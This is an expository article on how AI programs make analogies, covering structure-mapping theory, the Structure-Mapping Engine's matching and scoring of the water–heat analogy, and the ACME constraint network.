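# Analogy-making in artificial intelligence: how programs map a source onto a target, and where they fail

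## What an analogy is and why finding one is a search problem

An analogy applies what someone knows about one situation to another by matching the relations the two share. For instance, people learn about electric current by thinking of water in pipes. Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes it as a kind of similarity in which the things in two sets are related in the same way, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Researchers have been writing programs that make analogies since the 1960s, and they still disagree about how a program should do it.

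In 1973 a faulty analogy led Robert French, an American who later built analogy programs, to mistake a bidet for a toilet the first time he walked into a European bathroom. He easily recognized the sink, the oddly shaped bathtub, the towel rack and the mirror. The one object left was made of porcelain and had a drain and two faucets, apparently for rinsing it out, so he concluded that it was the toilet and used it as one. European toilets are often in a different room.

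The American bathroom is the *source* (some papers call it the base), the better-known situation that the analogy draws on. The European bathroom is the *target*, the situation French was trying to make sense of. A *mapping* is a set of correspondences between elements of the two, such as sink to sink and tub to tub. "This object is for use as a toilet" was a *candidate inference*, a statement carried over from the source because it is connected to the elements that matched, and called a candidate because it may be false.

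There were signs that this mapping was false, such as the two faucets, which American toilets don't have. The faucets are an example of *target resistance*, which occurs when facts about the target don't fit the structure someone is imposing on it. French assumed the faucets were for rinsing the thing out and kept the mapping. Resistance also keeps analogies from being arbitrary. In *Metaphor as change of representation*, Indurkhya (1994) argues that a novel metaphor can create a similarity, but the external world constrains which similarities it can create.

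### The stages of an analogy

Researchers usually divide analogy-making into stages, and a program that handles one stage well may not attempt the others.

The first step is retrieval, or bringing a source to mind. This was easy in French's case because one bathroom looks much like another. When the useful source looks nothing like the target, people mostly fail to think of it, even when experimenters can show that it is in their memory. Critics objected that memorizing a story in a laboratory is too unlike real remembering. So Trench and Minervino (2015), in a study that Gentner describes, used popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They gave people a scenario with the same structure as one in the film and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of participants used the film. When it didn't,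 30 percent did. Retrieval therefore depends heavily on *surface similarity*, meaning likeness of objects, words or appearance rather than relations. But some people do retrieve sources without it, and experts get better at retrieving by relations alone in their own field.

The next step is mapping, which Gentner calls the core process and which most analogy programs are about. After mapping, if the source contains a fact connected to the matched system and the target has no corresponding fact, the source fact becomes a candidate inference about the target. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give an example from Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who objected when the US Supreme Court invalidated parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2013. Ginsburg argued that discarding a law because it was working was like throwing away an umbrella in a storm because one is still dry. Umbrellas and laws have nothing in common as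 objects, but people know that throwing away the umbrella is a mistake, and the analogy suggests that discarding the law is one too.

The next step is to check the result. Gentner requires the interpretation and its inferences to be structurally consistent and not to contradict what one already knows about the target. If there is a goal, they should also be relevant to it. French's inference arguably passes all three tests. It fitted the rest of the mapping, it was relevant to his goal, and it contradicted nothing he knew about the room, with the possible exception of the faucets. But the check could draw only on what French knew about the target, and he was using an analogy because he didn't know much about it.

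The comparison may also make the shared pattern easier to notice and reuse later, especially if somebody names it. People can store the pattern as a schema, without the particulars. The comparison may also make it easier to see differences between parts that play the same role on both sides, such as the shapes of the two bathtubs.

### Writing a situation down

To hand any of this to a program, someone or something has to put the situation into a form the program can match. The usual scheme goes back to Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which treats a situation as a system of objects, attributes of objects, and relations between objects. Suppose water runs through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. In a notation close to the one Gentner and Forbus use, that comes out as:

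```
LIQUID(water)
GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial))
FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe)
CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)),
      FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe))
```

The word in capitals is a predicate, and the things in its parentheses are its arguments. LIQUID is an attribute because it describes a single object. PRESSURE is a function that picks out a dimension of an object. FLOW is a relation because it connects several objects, and the order of its arguments matters because it shows that the water flows from the beaker to the vial. CAUSE is a higher-order relation, or a relation between relations, so its arguments are whole statements.

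*Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact way to count the levels. An object has order 0, and a predicate has an order one higher than the highest order among its arguments. FLOW therefore has order 1, GREATER has order 2 (because PRESSURE is one of its arguments) and CAUSE has order 3. High-order predicates matter because they connect separate facts into a system, and many researchers think that people prefer to match connected systems over isolated facts, a preference known as *systematicity*.

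The distinction between attributes and relations also helps sort comparisons. Another planetary system shares both with the solar system, so the two are literally similar. Rutherford's atom shares only the relations, so comparing it to the solar system is an analogy. Electrons go around the nucleus as planets go around the sun, but the nucleus isn't hot and yellow. Coffee and the solar system share neither attributes nor relations.

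What counts as an object depends on the level of description. For Gentner, a rabbit, a rabbit's ear or a herd of rabbits can each be an object, as long as it functions as a whole at that level. Somebody has to choose the level and which facts to include. In the bathroom, French knew many of the mystery object's attributes, such as its material and its drain, but he lacked the one relation that would have helped, between the object and what people do with it.

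### Fido, Fluffy and Squeaky

The smallest useful example of a mapping is a pair of sentences from Gentner and Forbus: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." In the notation:

```
source:  CHASE(Fido, Fluffy)
target:  CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky)
```

Two rules determine which elements correspond. *Parallel connectivity* requires that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, role by role. Fido corresponds to Fluffy because both are chasers, and Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky because both are chased. The *one-to-one constraint* allows each element of one situation to correspond to at most one element of the other.

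The one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity are both needed to rule out matching Fluffy with Fluffy, which is tempting because Fluffy is in both sentences. If we add Fluffy–Fluffy to the two correct pairs, the Fluffy of the first sentence has two partners, Squeaky and Fluffy, which breaks the one-to-one constraint. If we instead start with Fluffy–Fluffy and pair the leftovers, Fido with Squeaky, the mapping is one-to-one, but it translates the first sentence as "Squeaky chased Fluffy", which reverses who chases whom in the second sentence. The two CHASE relations can't correspond under that pairing, so parallel connectivity rules it out.

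Experiments that Gentner and Forbus cite suggest that adults look for mappings that obey these constraints, although they find this harder when similar-looking objects play different roles. Children often match objects by appearance instead. Given a small, a medium and a large box to match with a medium, a large and an extra-large one, they tend to pair medium with medium, even though the medium box is the middle one in the first set and the smallest in the second. They do better when an adult labels the boxes' roles with names like "baby", "mommy" and "daddy".

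Once the mapping is in place, inferences are easy to draw. If Fido raced after Fluffy and so Fluffy hid, then perhaps Squeaky, who corresponds to Fluffy, hid as well. This inference fills a gap in the target with something that was not stated, so it would still have to be checked.

### Counting the possibilities

Anyone can do this by hand with two animals on each side. But with eight objects on each side, the first can go with any of eight partners, the second with any of the remaining seven, and so on. That makes 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 complete pairings of the objects, before considering any relations between them.

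Even this is too low, because it assumes that everything has a partner. The bathroom shows what's wrong with that assumption. With the sink, the tub, the rack and the mirror all taken, there was one porcelain object left over in the target and one toilet left over in the source, and pairing the leftovers was exactly the mistake. The correct mapping leaves both of them alone. So a program has to consider partial mappings too. Van Rooij and colleagues give the number of mappings between two descriptions with *n* elements each, where any number of elements may stay unpaired:

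Σ (from *k* = 0 to *n*) of C(*n*, *k*)² × *k*!

*k* is the number of pairs. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* elements take part, squared because we choose on both sides, and *k*! is the number of ways to pair up the chosen elements. For the animals, *n* is 2 and the sum is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, counting the mapping that pairs nothing. The sum is 13,327 for *n* = 6 and 1,441,729 for *n* = 8, and by *n* = 18 it exceeds the number of seconds since the universe began.

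*n* does not stay small either, because predicates as well as objects need partners. The comparison of the atom with the solar system is about as simple as a scientific analogy gets. Van Rooij and colleagues represent it with 11 elements on one side and 9 on the other, and the same way of counting, adapted to unequal sides, gives roughly 176 million mappings. Nearly all of them are nonsense, such as those that pair a planet with CAUSE. Analogy is a search problem because a program has to find the few good mappings without looking at all the bad ones.

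Relations add to the number of possible mappings, but they also rule many out. Once a program matches CHASE with CHASE, parallel connectivity determines how both animals are matched, which eliminates six of the seven mappings. This pruning may not be enough in larger cases, because finding the best mapping is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that is fast on every input. So analogy programs take shortcuts or restrict their inputs, and much of the disagreement between their designers is about which shortcuts to take.

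### The first programs, and five views

Walter Reitman's Argus, from the mid-1960s, was probably the first computer model of analogy-making. Its input was a word puzzle with four possible answers: bear is to pig as chair is to foot, table, coffee or strawberry? Argus used a network of concepts to work on the puzzle, and many later programs also use such a network.

Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY to solve the geometric puzzles of intelligence tests, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of five answer figures. In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, Evans (1964) describes the input as a handmade list of dots, lines and arcs with their coordinates. The program used this list to compute relations such as INSIDE and ABOVE, then searched for a rule that turned A into B and C into exactly one of the answers. Evans estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 questions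 on a 30-question test, though he had not yet run it on a complete one. The median student scored between 17 (ninth grade) and 20 (twelfth grade).

How much of a program's input people should prepare is still an open question. ANALOGY computed its own relations from low-level data. For many later programs, researchers typed in the relations by hand, which raises the question of how much of the analogy they had already made themselves. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions put in words. It takes the puzzle as plain text, without a list of objects or relations.

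There are five main views of how a machine should make analogies. French's bathroom looks a bit different under each:

- Align ready-made descriptions. Write down both bathrooms, match them symmetrically, and only then carry anything across. The Structure-Mapping Engine works this way.
- Let possible pairings compete. Bidet–toilet, bidet–sink and bidet–bathtub are all in play at once. Pairings that agree strengthen each other and pairings that clash weaken each other, until a network settles on a winner.
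- Build the descriptions during the search. Whether the faucets are for flushing or for washing is open at the start, and the description changes as the mapping takes shape. Copycat, a program for letter puzzles, is the standard example.
- Describe the target in the source's terms. Start from the American bathroom, which has a toilet in it, and go looking for the toilet. The name for this is *imposition*.
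- Learn from data. Nobody writes down any bathrooms or any rules for matching them, and a network picks up from examples whatever lets it give good answers.

These views differ on whether a mapping starts from both situations equally or from the source, and on who or what supplies the descriptions. They also differ on whether a program should drop the mapping, redescribe the target, or press on as French did when the target doesn't fit. For systems that learn, another question is whether they follow relations at all or just familiar surface features. Gentner cites one study in which the language model GPT-3 did quite well on a set of analogy problems and another in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems outside their training data. Those models are now several generations old. In 2025, Gentner and Forbus still considered it an open question whether generative AI can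 do analogy without help from a symbolic system. All of these programs could also be good at mapping but bad at retrieval, which raises the question of whether a machine can come up with a useful analogy that nobody has set up for it.

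## Matching shared relations with the Structure-Mapping Engine

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) aligns two finished descriptions. Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built it in 1986 to simulate Gentner's theory of how people understand analogies. Researchers still use it, alone and as part of larger programs.

### What people keep and what they drop

Gentner proposed in 1983 that people use an analogy to convey that a system of relations in the source also holds in the target. When we compare heat with water, for example, a metal bar corresponds to a pipe, even though the bar is solid, because heat travels through the bar as water travels through the pipe.

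*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) gives rules for what people carry over from the source to the target. People pair up the objects and discard facts about single objects, such as that water is a liquid, unless those facts belong to some larger structure. They tend to keep relations between objects. When they can't keep all of the relations, they favor those that belong to a connected system, a preference called systematicity. Throughout, each item in the source can match at most one item in the target (the one-to-one constraint), and if two relations match, the things they relate must match too (parallel connectivity).

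None of these rules depends on the subject matter. Some other programs gave extra weight to particular relations. Patrick Winston's, for example, concentrated on causes. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, argue against this. If CAUSE gets extra weight, it is unclear whether PREVENT, ENABLE and HAMPER should get it too. Causes may be critical for understanding a story, but spatial relations may matter more for navigation. In their view, a relation is important when it belongs to a large, deep structure that both situations share, so nobody has to choose the important relations beforehand.

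Besides analogy and literal similarity, the theory includes matches of mere appearance. "The road is like a silver ribbon" is one, because the road and the ribbon look alike but share few relations.

In the 1989 program, each kind of match had its own set of rules, and whoever ran the program had to choose a set. This was awkward as a model of people, who often don't know what kind of match they are about to find. The current version always tries to match everything, including attributes. Whether the result counts as an analogy, a literal similarity or a surface match depends on what matched, and many comparisons fall in between.

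### Water flow and heat flow

The standard demonstration of SME explains heat by comparing it to water. Water runs through a pipe from a large beaker to a small vial. Heat runs through a metal bar from a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. In the notation of the previous section, the two descriptions are:

```
source:
CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)),
      FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe))
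GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))
LIQUID(water)
FLAT-TOP(water)

target:
GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar)
LIQUID(coffee)
FLAT-TOP(coffee)
```

The target has no CAUSE relation. It represents the knowledge of someone who has noticed that the coffee is warmer than the ice cube and that heat flows from one to the other, but hasn't connected the two facts.

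SME starts by pairing every statement in the source with every statement in the target that has the same predicate. It does this in parallel without checking whether the pairs are compatible, which is why Gentner and Forbus call this stage a "structurally blind free-for-all". It pairs FLOW with FLOW and LIQUID with LIQUID. The source has two GREATER statements, one comparing pressures and the other diameters, and SME pairs both with the target's only GREATER statement, which compares temperatures.

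For each of these pairs, SME then proposes matches between the arguments, role by role. The FLOW pair gives water–heat, beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube and pipe–bar. The LIQUID and FLAT-TOP pairs both give water–coffee. One GREATER pair gives PRESSURE–TEMPERATURE and the other gives DIAMETER–TEMPERATURE. SME lets different functions like these match when a larger match calls for it, but by default relations and attributes must be identical. People also match one dimension to another, as in "Her IQ is through the roof", which treats intelligence as height.

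This produces 14 local matches out of 140 possible pairs, since the source has 14 items, counting both objects and statements, and the target has 10. SME leaves out most of the nonsensical pairs, such as the beaker with heat.

But the 14 matches contradict each other. Water can't correspond to both heat and coffee, coffee can't correspond to both water and the beaker, and the temperature of the coffee can't correspond to both the pressure in the beaker and the beaker's diameter.

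Next, SME removes any match whose arguments failed to match, since it would violate parallel connectivity, and marks the pairs of matches that would violate the one-to-one constraint. It then groups the matches into internally consistent clusters called *kernels*. This example has five kernels, one each for pressure, diameter, flow, liquid and flat top. Each consists of a matching pair of statements and everything below it.

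SME also gives every match a score. In the 1989 version, a match gets some points of its own, mainly for having the same predicate on both sides, and then passes 80 percent of its score down to the matches between its arguments. For example, the match between the two FLOW statements scores 0.79. Pipe–bar has no other support, so it gets 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. Beaker–coffee gets the same 0.632 from FLOW, plus 0.570 from the pressure match and another 0.570 from the diameter match. SME combines such evidence so that the total can approach 1 but never pass it:

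1 − (1 − 0.632) × (1 − 0.570) × (1 − 0.570) = 0.932

SME implements systematicity by giving each match evidence from all the matches above it in the structure. A match deep inside a large matching structure therefore scores higher than one that belongs to an isolated fact. SME scores a whole mapping by adding up the scores of its matches.

Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *Structural Evaluation of Analogies*, conjecture that natural descriptions contain far more facts about appearance, and other low-order facts, than higher-order relations. If they are right, scoring analogies by simply counting matches would often favor the comparison with the most similarities in appearance.

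In the last stage SME merges kernels into complete mappings. The 1989 version finds three:

| What matches | Objects paired | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature, flow with flow | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 |
| Diameter with temperature | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 |
| Liquid with liquid, flat top with flat top | water–coffee | 2.44 |

SME selects pressure over diameter because CAUSE connects the pressure difference to the flow in the source, and nothing connects the diameter difference to anything. SME merges kernels that belong to the same source structure before it tries other combinations, so it joins the flow kernel to the pressure kernel and leaves the diameter kernel on its own. CAUSE decides the outcome in this way even though it has no partner in the target and adds nothing to the score. The diameter and flow kernels are compatible,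 since they map the beaker and the vial to the same objects. If SME had merged them, the mapping would also have scored 5.99, because matching diameters adds as much to the score as matching pressures.

It also supplies the inference. SME looks for source statements that have no partner themselves but contain parts that do. CAUSE is one, so SME copies it into the target and replaces each part with its counterpart:

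```
CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)),
      FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar))
```

SME infers that the heat flows because the coffee is warmer than the ice cube. It does not infer that the coffee has a larger diameter than the ice cube, because the statement about diameters isn't connected to anything in the winning mapping.

If the target description had left out the flow of heat, SME would have inferred that too. But then water and the pipe would have had no counterparts, and SME would have had to create placeholders for them, meaning "something like water" and "something like a pipe".

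The beaker's diameter matters in some comparisons with water. Suppose the target is a metal ball bearing and a glass marble that have equal mass but different specific heats, meaning they take up different amounts of heat for each degree they warm. The diameter is then relevant because it affects how much water the beaker holds. Falkenhainer and colleagues use this case to show that the same source can contribute different facts to different targets.

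They also ran SME on the solar system and Rutherford's atom. The best mapping, with a score of 6.03, pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and matches the difference in their masses. Another mapping, which scores 4.04, pairs the same objects but matches the difference in temperature between sun and planet with the difference in mass between nucleus and electron. It scores lower mainly because the temperatures aren't part of any system that the atom shares. Adding more facts about heat in the solar system wouldn't change this unless the atom had matching facts.

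### The price of the best mapping

The 1989 version of SME builds all the consistent mappings that can't be enlarged, then ranks them. This is fast when the descriptions have a lot of structure, but otherwise the time taken by the last merging step can grow like the factorial of the input size. The worst inputs are long lists of unconnected facts that use the same few predicates. For example, SME ran for hours without finishing a comparison of the two American baseball leagues, which were described with facts like MALE(catcher) and BATS(left fielder). On a problem from PHINEAS, a program that used SME to form physical theories, adding more structure to the description cut the time from 53 minutes to 34 seconds.

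Finding the best mapping is hard in itself, apart from any inefficiency in the 1989 program. Suppose the source is a list of who knows whom among a hundred people, and the target is a group of ten people who all know each other. A mapping that matches every fact in the target has to pick out ten people in the source who all know each other, and there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to check. Finding such a group is an NP-hard problem known as the clique problem, and a program that always found the best mapping quickly would solve it quickly too. The difficulty comes from requiring a one-to-one correspondence. Each "knows" statement is easy to match on its own, but every choice of a partner restricts all the others.

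Intractability is a problem for the theory as well as for the software. *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* argues that because brains have finite resources, people can't be making analogies by an intractable computation. Either people don't find the best mapping, or their inputs are special in some way.

Forbus's group took the first option and gave up the guarantee of finding the best mapping. The current version of SME uses a greedy merge, which works like this:

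1. Rank the kernels by score.
2. Start a mapping with the best one.
3. Go down the list and add each kernel that is consistent with what is already in the mapping.
4. To get an alternative mapping, start again from the best kernel left over.

As in the water example, SME first merges kernels that share a source structure and then merges the results. By default, it returns at most three mappings and drops any that score more than 20 percent below the best. Forbus and colleagues intend these limits partly to model people, who can consider more than one interpretation of an analogy but not dozens.

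SME's worst-case running time is of order *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of items in a description. The *n*² arises because each item on one side could match each item on the other. Doubling the size of both descriptions therefore multiplies the worst-case time by a little more than four. In practice, SME rarely gets near the worst case. The number of local matches averaged 2 percent of the theoretical maximum on physics problems and about 30 percent on small visual puzzles. SME keeps this number down partly by not letting very common connectives, such as AND and the equals sign, start a match on their own. Without that rule, the number of local matches on a set of thermodynamics problems nearly triples.

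The greedy merge can miss the best mapping. Suppose one kernel scores 10 and conflicts with two others, which score 6 each and are compatible with each other. The greedy merge takes the 10 and must then exclude the other two, which together would have scored 12. SME also builds alternative mappings, and one of these may start from one of the kernels that score 6 and add the other.

Forbus and colleagues say that they have never seen a group of small kernels outscore a large one in natural descriptions. The failures they have seen came from descriptions with many large kernels that conflict with each other, including some complicated diagrams. In an early test on 56 analogies, the greedy merge found the same best mapping as the exhaustive version in 52. Tijl Grootswagers later wrote an independent version, which matched the exhaustive search 87.5 percent of the time on artificial pairs of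 structures and 99.89 percent of the time on descriptions of plays. The artificial pairs were probably harder because nobody wrote them to tell a coherent story. Long before, Veale and Keane (1997) had raised the question of how such shortcuts perform on difficult cases in *The Competence of Sub-Optimal Theories of Structure Mapping on Hard Analogies*.

Van Rooij and colleagues take the other option and consider special inputs. They proved that finding the best mapping is tractable when there are few objects, even if there are many relations. A program can then try every way of pairing the objects and check which relations match under each pairing. The water example has four objects on each side, which gives only 209 pairings, including partial ones. So for the analogies that psychologists usually study, people could in principle be finding the best mapping.

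The number of possible pairings grows quickly from 209 as objects are added. Forbus and colleagues looked at the descriptions that their larger programs use. The geometric puzzles had 2.5 objects on average, but the physics problems had 32, and with 32 objects on each side there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pair them. If people solve such problems by analogy, and represent them in anything like this much detail, they must be using some shortcut. But nobody knows how many objects a student has in mind while comparing two physics problems.

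### Do people match this way?

The best-known test of systematicity compares a story about an old hawk named Karla with variations on it. Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses. Karla realizes that the hunter wants feathers and offers some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the analogous story, a country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack, realizes that its neighbor wants its computers, and offers to sell some. The neighbor promises not to attack again. In the lookalike story, Zerdia is an eagle who gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a similar promise, but the sportsman shoots her anyway, using a bolt fitted with her feathers.

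People judged the analogous stories to be the sounder basis for inferences, even though the lookalike stories came to mind more easily. Using its analogy rules, SME scored the story about the country 22.4 and the one about the eagle 16.8. Its rules for mere appearance reversed the order, scoring the country story 6.4 and the eagle story 7.7. SME's rankings agreed well with people's across all five sets of stories encoded for it, but five is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the encodings themselves.

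In *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, Gentner and Kurtz (2006) point out another weakness of the hawk stories. The stories contain many relations and only a few characters, so people may have favored relations because there were more of them. Gentner and Kurtz therefore used pairs of single sentences, which let them compare the effect of one relation with that of one object. People still accepted a pair as analogous mainly when the relations matched. Objects mattered more when people rated how similar the sentences were, which fits the idea that similarity depends on both relations and objects.

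People don't always match objects by their relations, though. In a study by Markman and Gentner, participants saw one picture of a man repairing a robot and another of a robot repairing a car, and had to say what in the second picture went with the robot in the first. They chose the other robot about 65 percent of the time, although the car was the one being repaired, like the first robot. This fell to 30 percent when participants had first rated how similar the two scenes were, so comparing the scenes as wholes seems to help people see the relational match.

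Systematicity also affects inferences. Mary Lassaline told people about two fictitious animals that shared some properties and asked how likely one animal was to have a further property of the other, such as attacks of paranoia. People thought it more likely if one of the shared properties caused the further property in the animal known to have it. Adding a causal relation unrelated to the inferred property made no difference. SME gives the same result when it compares the two animals and scores how much of the matching structure supports the inference.

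These findings concern what people prefer, and a program with quite different stages could produce the same preferences. The order of SME's stages leads to a more unusual prediction, about speed. When people judge whether two things are the same or different, a very unlike pair produces few local matches in the first stage, so they can answer "different" without going any further. When people have to name a difference, they usually name one between parts that play the same role, so they have to finish the alignment first. Alignment is faster for similar things because one big kernel dominates. People should therefore be faster with dissimilar pairs on the first task and faster with similar pairs on the second. Sagi, Gentner and Lovett found both effects in 2012, and Forbus and colleagues know of no other simulation that predicts this pattern. Timed experiments on metaphors also provide evidence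 about whether alignment comes first.

### From sketches to Raven's matrices

For its first two decades, SME mostly worked on descriptions that researchers had typed in. CogSketch, a program from Forbus's laboratory, produces descriptions from drawings. A user sketches a figure or pastes it in from a slide, and CogSketch computes relations such as "above", "inside" and "partially overlapping". It can describe a figure at the level of whole objects, groups of objects, or the edges of a single shape.

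Forbus's group used SME to revisit the geometric puzzles that Evans had given to ANALOGY in the 1960s. SME finds the differences between figures A and B, and then between figure C and each possible answer. It then compares these sets of differences, and the model picks the answer whose differences from C are most like those between A and B. If no answer fits well, the model tries another way of representing the shapes, for example as reflected instead of rotated. People take longer on the puzzles where the model has to do this. In an extended version, the changes of strategy and the number of elements to keep in mind together account for 95 percent of the variance in people's response times.

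The group also had the model pick the one picture out of six that doesn't belong. It solved 39 of 45 problems, and the six it missed were among the hardest for people.

The most prominent result is on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of figures by working out how the figures change along the rows and columns. Gentner and Forbus report that the CogSketch model scores in the 61st percentile, somewhat better than the typical person, and take this as evidence that SME performs in a humanlike way. The score shows that alignment is good enough for a demanding test once something supplies suitable descriptions. The response times are probably stronger evidence that people solve the puzzles this way, since a program could reach the 61st percentile by a method that no person uses. The score also depends on the whole system, including how CogSketch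 chooses what to describe and how it redescribes it.

SME has also done well outside visual puzzles. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students, tested a system called Companion on physics problems like those in the exams. Companion could solve equations but didn't know the equations of physics, so it had to find a similar worked solution, align it with the new problem using SME, and take the equations from there. The testing service wrote the problems and solutions without knowing how Companion worked, so it couldn't have tailored them to SME. Companion quickly learned to handle problems with different numbers, different everyday objects, irrelevant events, or a different quantity to solve for. It also solved problems that combined two simpler ones.

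The most widespread practical use of SME is in sketch worksheets for students. A geoscience instructor, for instance, draws a correct solution in CogSketch and attaches advice to the important facts in it. When a student draws an answer, SME aligns the two sketches and finds where corresponding parts differ, and the student gets the advice attached to those differences. Alignment is useful because a student's drawing never looks exactly like the instructor's, but is still correct if its parts stand in the right relations to each other. Teachers have used the worksheets with students of several ages.

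### Identical relations

The water example worked because both descriptions used the word FLOW. If the researchers had written FLOW for the water and CONDUCT for the heat, the two statements wouldn't have matched by default, and SME would have had no basis for inferring that anything causes the heat to flow.

SME requires matched relations to be identical because structural consistency alone isn't enough to keep a mapping sensible. Falkenhainer and colleagues tried the water example with rules that let almost any predicate match any other. SME produced 74 local matches instead of 14, and 26 mappings instead of three. All of these mappings were structurally consistent, but four tied for first place, and one inference was that the liquidity of the coffee is greater than the diameter of the ice cube.

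People match relations more flexibly than SME does by default. They match "John bought the pamphlet" with "Alex took the pamphlet", but not with "Alex folded the pamphlet". Gentner and Kurtz found that people commonly accepted pairs whose relations overlapped in meaning without being synonymous, but took longer over them. This suggests that people do some extra work to make the relations fit.

SME can relax the rule in a similar way. If a larger structure suggests the match, two different relations may correspond as long as both are kinds of a closely related, more general relation. For example, buying can match taking because both are ways of obtaining. Identical relations are still preferred. The relaxed rule requires a hierarchy of concepts in which someone has already classified buying and taking as kinds of obtaining.

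SME's matches depend on how descriptions are worded as well as what they mean. SME treats RED(block) and "the COLOR of the block equals RED" as different, although they are logically equivalent. It also finds nothing to match when one description labels a story simply as a Greek myth and another says that the melting of the wax caused Icarus to fall, even though both can be accurate. This is why critics charge that whoever prepares the descriptions by hand has already made much of the analogy.

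### What the score leaves out

SME contains no knowledge about water or heat, and its score measures only how much structure matches and how deep it goes. The 1989 score also grows with the size of the descriptions. The analogy between the hawk and the country of Zerdia scored 22.4 and the water example scored 5.99, but that doesn't make the hawk analogy better. Scores can be safely compared only when the analogies share a source or a target.

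Newer versions of SME also score the candidate inferences. The support score measures how much of the matching structure supports an inference, and the extrapolation score measures how much of the inference goes beyond what matched. High extrapolation might be welcome in brainstorming but unwelcome in a routine physics problem. Neither score depends on whether the inference is true, so other programs or people have to check that.

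The history of the heat analogy shows why someone has to check whether an inference is true. Scientists who compared heat to water correctly inferred that heat flows because of a difference in temperature. They also inferred that a substance like water does the flowing, which they named caloric, but no such substance exists. Both inferences carry over parts of the same connected system, so an alignment program that has no other information about heat has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

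## Letting all possible pairings compete in a network

SME never breaks its structural rules. It rejects a mapping that reverses who chases whom, however much the two Fluffys resemble each other. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard thought people were less strict. In their theory, structure is one of several *soft constraints*, which count for or against a mapping but can't rule one out, so other constraints can outweigh structure if they are strong enough.

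The theory's three constraints are structure, similarity of meaning, and purpose. According to *Analog mind*, a later overview of the theory, they "jointly encourage coherence in analogical thinking". Structure includes the one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity, but only as preferences. Similarity favors pairing things with related meanings, and purpose favors pairings that matter to the person's goal. Gentner brings in the goal when people check a finished analogy, whereas Holyoak and Thagard let it affect which elements get paired.

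### How ACME settles on a mapping

Holyoak and Thagard put the theory into a program in 1989. ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine, turns the search for a mapping into a contest inside a network:

1. Make a unit for every possible pairing of objects, of predicates and of whole statements. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the network currently favors that pairing.
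2. Put excitatory links between pairings that support each other. If two statements match, for example, that supports matching their predicates and their arguments.
3. Put inhibitory links between rivals, meaning pairings that would give one element two partners.
4. Add two special units that are always fully active. One supports pairs of predicates with similar meanings, and the other supports pairings that matter to the goal.
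5. Start every other unit near zero and update them all, round after round, until the activations stop changing. The most active pairings are the mapping.

The update rule for a unit *j* is:

```
a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − d) + E_j × (max − a_j(t)) + I_j × (a_j(t) − min)
```

Here *a_j(t)* is the unit's activation in round *t*, and *d* is the fraction that decays each round. *E_j* is the total excitation the unit receives, where each excitatory link contributes its weight times the activation of the unit at the other end. *I_j* is the same sum for the inhibitory links, whose weights are negative. Units with negative activation add nothing to either sum. A unit's activation can range from *min* to *max*, and excitation has less effect as it nears *max*, as does inhibition near *min*.

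### Fido and Fluffy compete

Suppose the source is "Fido chased Fluffy" and the target is "Fluffy chased Squeaky". ACME pairs arguments by position, so it would pair Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky, and no other pairings would compete with these. To create competition, we add a unit for Fluffy–Fluffy and give it some support because the names are identical. This unit and the numbers below are only for illustration.

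CHASE–CHASE has no competitor, so we can fix its activation at 1. It excites Fido–Fluffy and Fluffy–Squeaky, which also excite each other, all with a weight of 0.1. Fluffy–Fluffy would give each Fluffy a second partner, so it competes with both of those pairings through links with a weight of −0.2. Decay is 0.1, *max* is 1, *min* is −1, and the three competing units start at 0.01.

In the first round, Fido–Fluffy keeps 90% of its old activation of 0.01, which is 0.009. Its excitation is 0.1 × 1 from CHASE–CHASE plus 0.1 × 0.01 from Fluffy–Squeaky, or 0.101, and multiplying this by (1 − 0.01) gives 0.100. Its inhibition is −0.2 × 0.01, and multiplying this by (0.01 + 1) gives −0.002. The new activation is the sum of these three results, 0.107. Fluffy–Squeaky always has the same activation as Fido–Fluffy because its links are the same.

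The table has two runs. They differ only in how much support Fluffy–Fluffy gets for identity.

| Round | Each correct pairing (identity 0.05) | Fluffy–Fluffy (identity 0.05) | Each correct pairing (identity 0.3) | Fluffy–Fluffy (identity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
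| Settled | 0.62 | −0.50 | −0.14 | 0.75 |

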